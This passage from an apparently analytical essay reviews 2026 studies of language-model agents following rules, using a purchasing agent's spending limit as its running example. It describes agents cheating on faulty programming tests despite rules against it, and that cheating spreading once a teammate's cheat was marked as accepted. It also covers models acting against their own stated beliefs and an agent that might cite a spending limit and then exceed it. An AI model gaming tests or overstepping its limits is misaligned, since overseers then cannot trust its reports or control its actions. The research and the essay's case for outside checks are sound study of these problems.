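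Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same problem in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a small map drawn in text, collecting a key and unlocking a door on the way. From its activations, the researchers estimated where it took itself to be, and from its moves they inferred which positions it valued. They then calculated

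gap = expected value of the best available move − expected value of the move it made,

using the model's estimated beliefs for both terms. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore brought its moves closer to its apparent beliefs and preferences, though some of the remaining gap may be measurement error. The inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, when guessing among the four directions would get 25%. Three examples are easier to interpret: the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway.

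Okcu and colleagues also cut the reasoning off partway and added a claim that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if its confidence in its original choice had been below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time if its confidence had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only about 10% of cases. This is encouraging for the reasoning loop because it means a written verdict can change an action. However, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. If a purchasing agent is similar, much of its compliance trace may explain a decision it has already made.

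Some patients with prefrontal damage can also state a rule but fail to apply it, according to Bandara and colleagues, who cite Antonio Damasio. Someone who used these patients as a model for agents would have predicted that an agent might cite a spending limit and then exceed it. The models that Chen and colleagues tested showed much the same gap between stating a rule and applying it, so the analogy could have led a researcher to the right experiment.

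The comparison with patients is less helpful about the cause or the remedy. The patients have lost brain tissue, and nothing comparable has happened to the model. Bandara and colleagues take the patients to show that self-governance requires active reasoning before each action, so they have the agent write out its reasoning. But if I were responsible for such a patient's bank account, I would want a second signature on each withdrawal, because I wouldn't expect much from asking him to explain the rules first.

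### One rule, applied from inside and from outside

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to comparing a rule that models apply to themselves with the same rule enforced by outside software. Wang first measured each of 16 models' accuracy in eight subjects, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. The models then worked on tasks that each combined two subjects, and in most versions they could answer, use a tool or hand the work over. A confident failure is a wrong answer that a model gave without help in one of its weak subjects.

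| What Wang provided | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 0.600 |
| The model's own scores in each subject | 0.605 |
| The scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| Outside software that enforced limits based on the scores | 0.143 |

Showing models their own scores made no detectable difference, but adding an instruction helped a little. The version with scores and an instruction is the most like the reasoning loop, because the model had the rule and the facts it needed and only had to apply them. Outside software cut the rate by 76% compared with the task alone.

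Part of that drop occurs because the measure never counts a hand-off as a failure. Software that reassigned every task in a weak subject would record no failures there, even if the recipients got every task wrong. A fairer measure is the share of tasks that end in a correct answer. Outside routing raised that share from 37.3% to 47.5% when the recipients were right only about half the time, and Wang calculates that it would rise to about 62% if they were right 80% of the time. The benefit depends on having competent recipients, and 38.7% of the hand-offs were unnecessary.

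Wang also tried using the models' confidence to decide which tasks to hand over. This handed over 48.4% of tasks and cut confident failures by 49.8%. Handing over the same number of tasks at random would have cut them by about 48%, so the models' confidence was nearly useless as a guide. Their measured record in each subject was far more useful.

The models are old. They include Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the only leading proprietary model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may follow the instruction much better. Twenty people who tried the tasks had no confident failures, but they had found the original questions very easy, so they had little to be overconfident about. The rule was also easy for software to apply, since a program can look up a list of weak subjects as easily as it can compare an order with $10,000. A program would struggle to apply "don't buy from a supplier who seems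 dishonest", so the company might have to rely on a model's judgement for that rule.

### Agents that see others break the rule

Each model in Wang's tasks worked alone. An employee's respect for a rule also depends on whether her colleagues get away with breaking it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether the same is true of agents. Vaid gave them programming problems in which one test was faulty, so an honest solution would always fail it. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task properly. Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-5.6.

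Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a shared record showing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted by an automatic check. Both groups had the same rule in their instructions. Cheating was also more common when Vaid added a sentence telling lone agents that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence.

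Vaid had predicted this from research on people, who tend to copy what others in their group do, especially if the group approves. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high for a cheat no longer recorded as accepted. A simpler explanation for much of this copying is that the cheat showed agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. The comparison with people correctly predicted that approval would matter, but it probably explains only part of the cheating.

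These experiments also show how outside enforcement can backfire. The automatic check tested only whether a program passed the tests, so it approved the cheats, and its approval encouraged other agents to cheat. In another experiment, Vaid used an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated anyway. If the reviewer caught their cheats at the same rate, about 0.2% of submissions (59/172 × 1/172) would be approved cheats. The reviewer did little to deter cheating, but it would have prevented almost all the harm.

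A shared order log poses the equivalent danger for the supermarket chain. If the guardrail accepts a split order from one store's agent, agents at other stores could learn from the log to split their orders too. The company would do better to check the total ordered from each supplier before marking any order as accepted.

The agents' lack of lasting memory is useful here, because a company can often remove the lesson that cheating works by starting a new conversation, while an employee would still remember it the next day. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%.

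One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Its instructions contained the same rule as the other models' instructions, so the difference must come from the model itself, and its training is an obvious candidate. This is the best evidence here that training can make a model follow a rule in its prompt much more reliably. But the evidence comes from one model on one kind of task, and Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

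### When the agent disagrees with its own check

Even if training produces an agent that examines its own work carefully, the agent will sometimes reach a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Philosophers use the term epistemic akrasia for believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. The natural remedy is to have the agent drop any conclusion that fails its own assessment. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that such a veto can make an agent worse at telling good reasoning from bad, even if the self-assessment is usually right.

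Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that a reliable reviewer has warned the agent about. The reasoning is bad for 900 of them and sound for 100. The agent earns one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping a bad one, and scores nothing for dropping either. It has some internal signal, such as a sense of confidence, that is present for 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the bad ones. If it keeps only those 140, it scores 95 − 45 = 50, compared with 0 for dropping everything.

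The self-assessment doesn't have access to this signal and uses a different clue. It rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions, 57 of them sound and 44 bad, so a veto would lower the score to 50 − 57 + 44 = 37. The self-assessment is right in 920 of all 1,000 cases, but a veto changes the outcome only when the self-assessment disagrees with the agent, and the self-assessment is wrong in most of those cases.

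Agolli thinks the agent should still use its self-assessment. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, the self-assessment rejects 101, of which 44 are bad, and approves 39, of which 1 is bad, so a rejection is a good reason to look again. If a perfect check subtracts 0.2 points, checking all 101 and reporting only the 57 good ones scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, while reporting all 101 unchecked scores 13. Agolli would also give the self-assessment access to the missing signal but let it keep its own ways of finding mistakes. Simply training the agent to agree with itself would be risky, because it might learn to approve whatever it already believed.

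Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown a current system to have this structure. The example also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is unrealistic for purchasing. Suppose a bad order loses w times as much as a good order earns. Acting on the 101 disputed conclusions is then worth 57 − 44w, which is negative when w is above about 1.3. An unauthorised $45,000 order could easily be that much worse than a short delay to a legitimate one, so a veto on placing the order would make sense even with Agolli's numbers. Agolli accepts that a self-assessment may deserve more authority over risky actions than over beliefs.

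The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail or a human reviewer. A company deciding whether to let one overrule its agent should look at the cases where the two disagree, since overall accuracy can hide poor performance there. Wang reports roughly this kind of figure: the model would have failed 61.3% of the tasks that the outside software handed over. The hand-offs were worthwhile overall unless an unnecessary one cost more than about 1.6 times what a prevented failure saved. For a large order, an unnecessary hand-off takes a few minutes of a manager's time and a failure could cost thousands of dollars, so the company should let the software overrule the agent.
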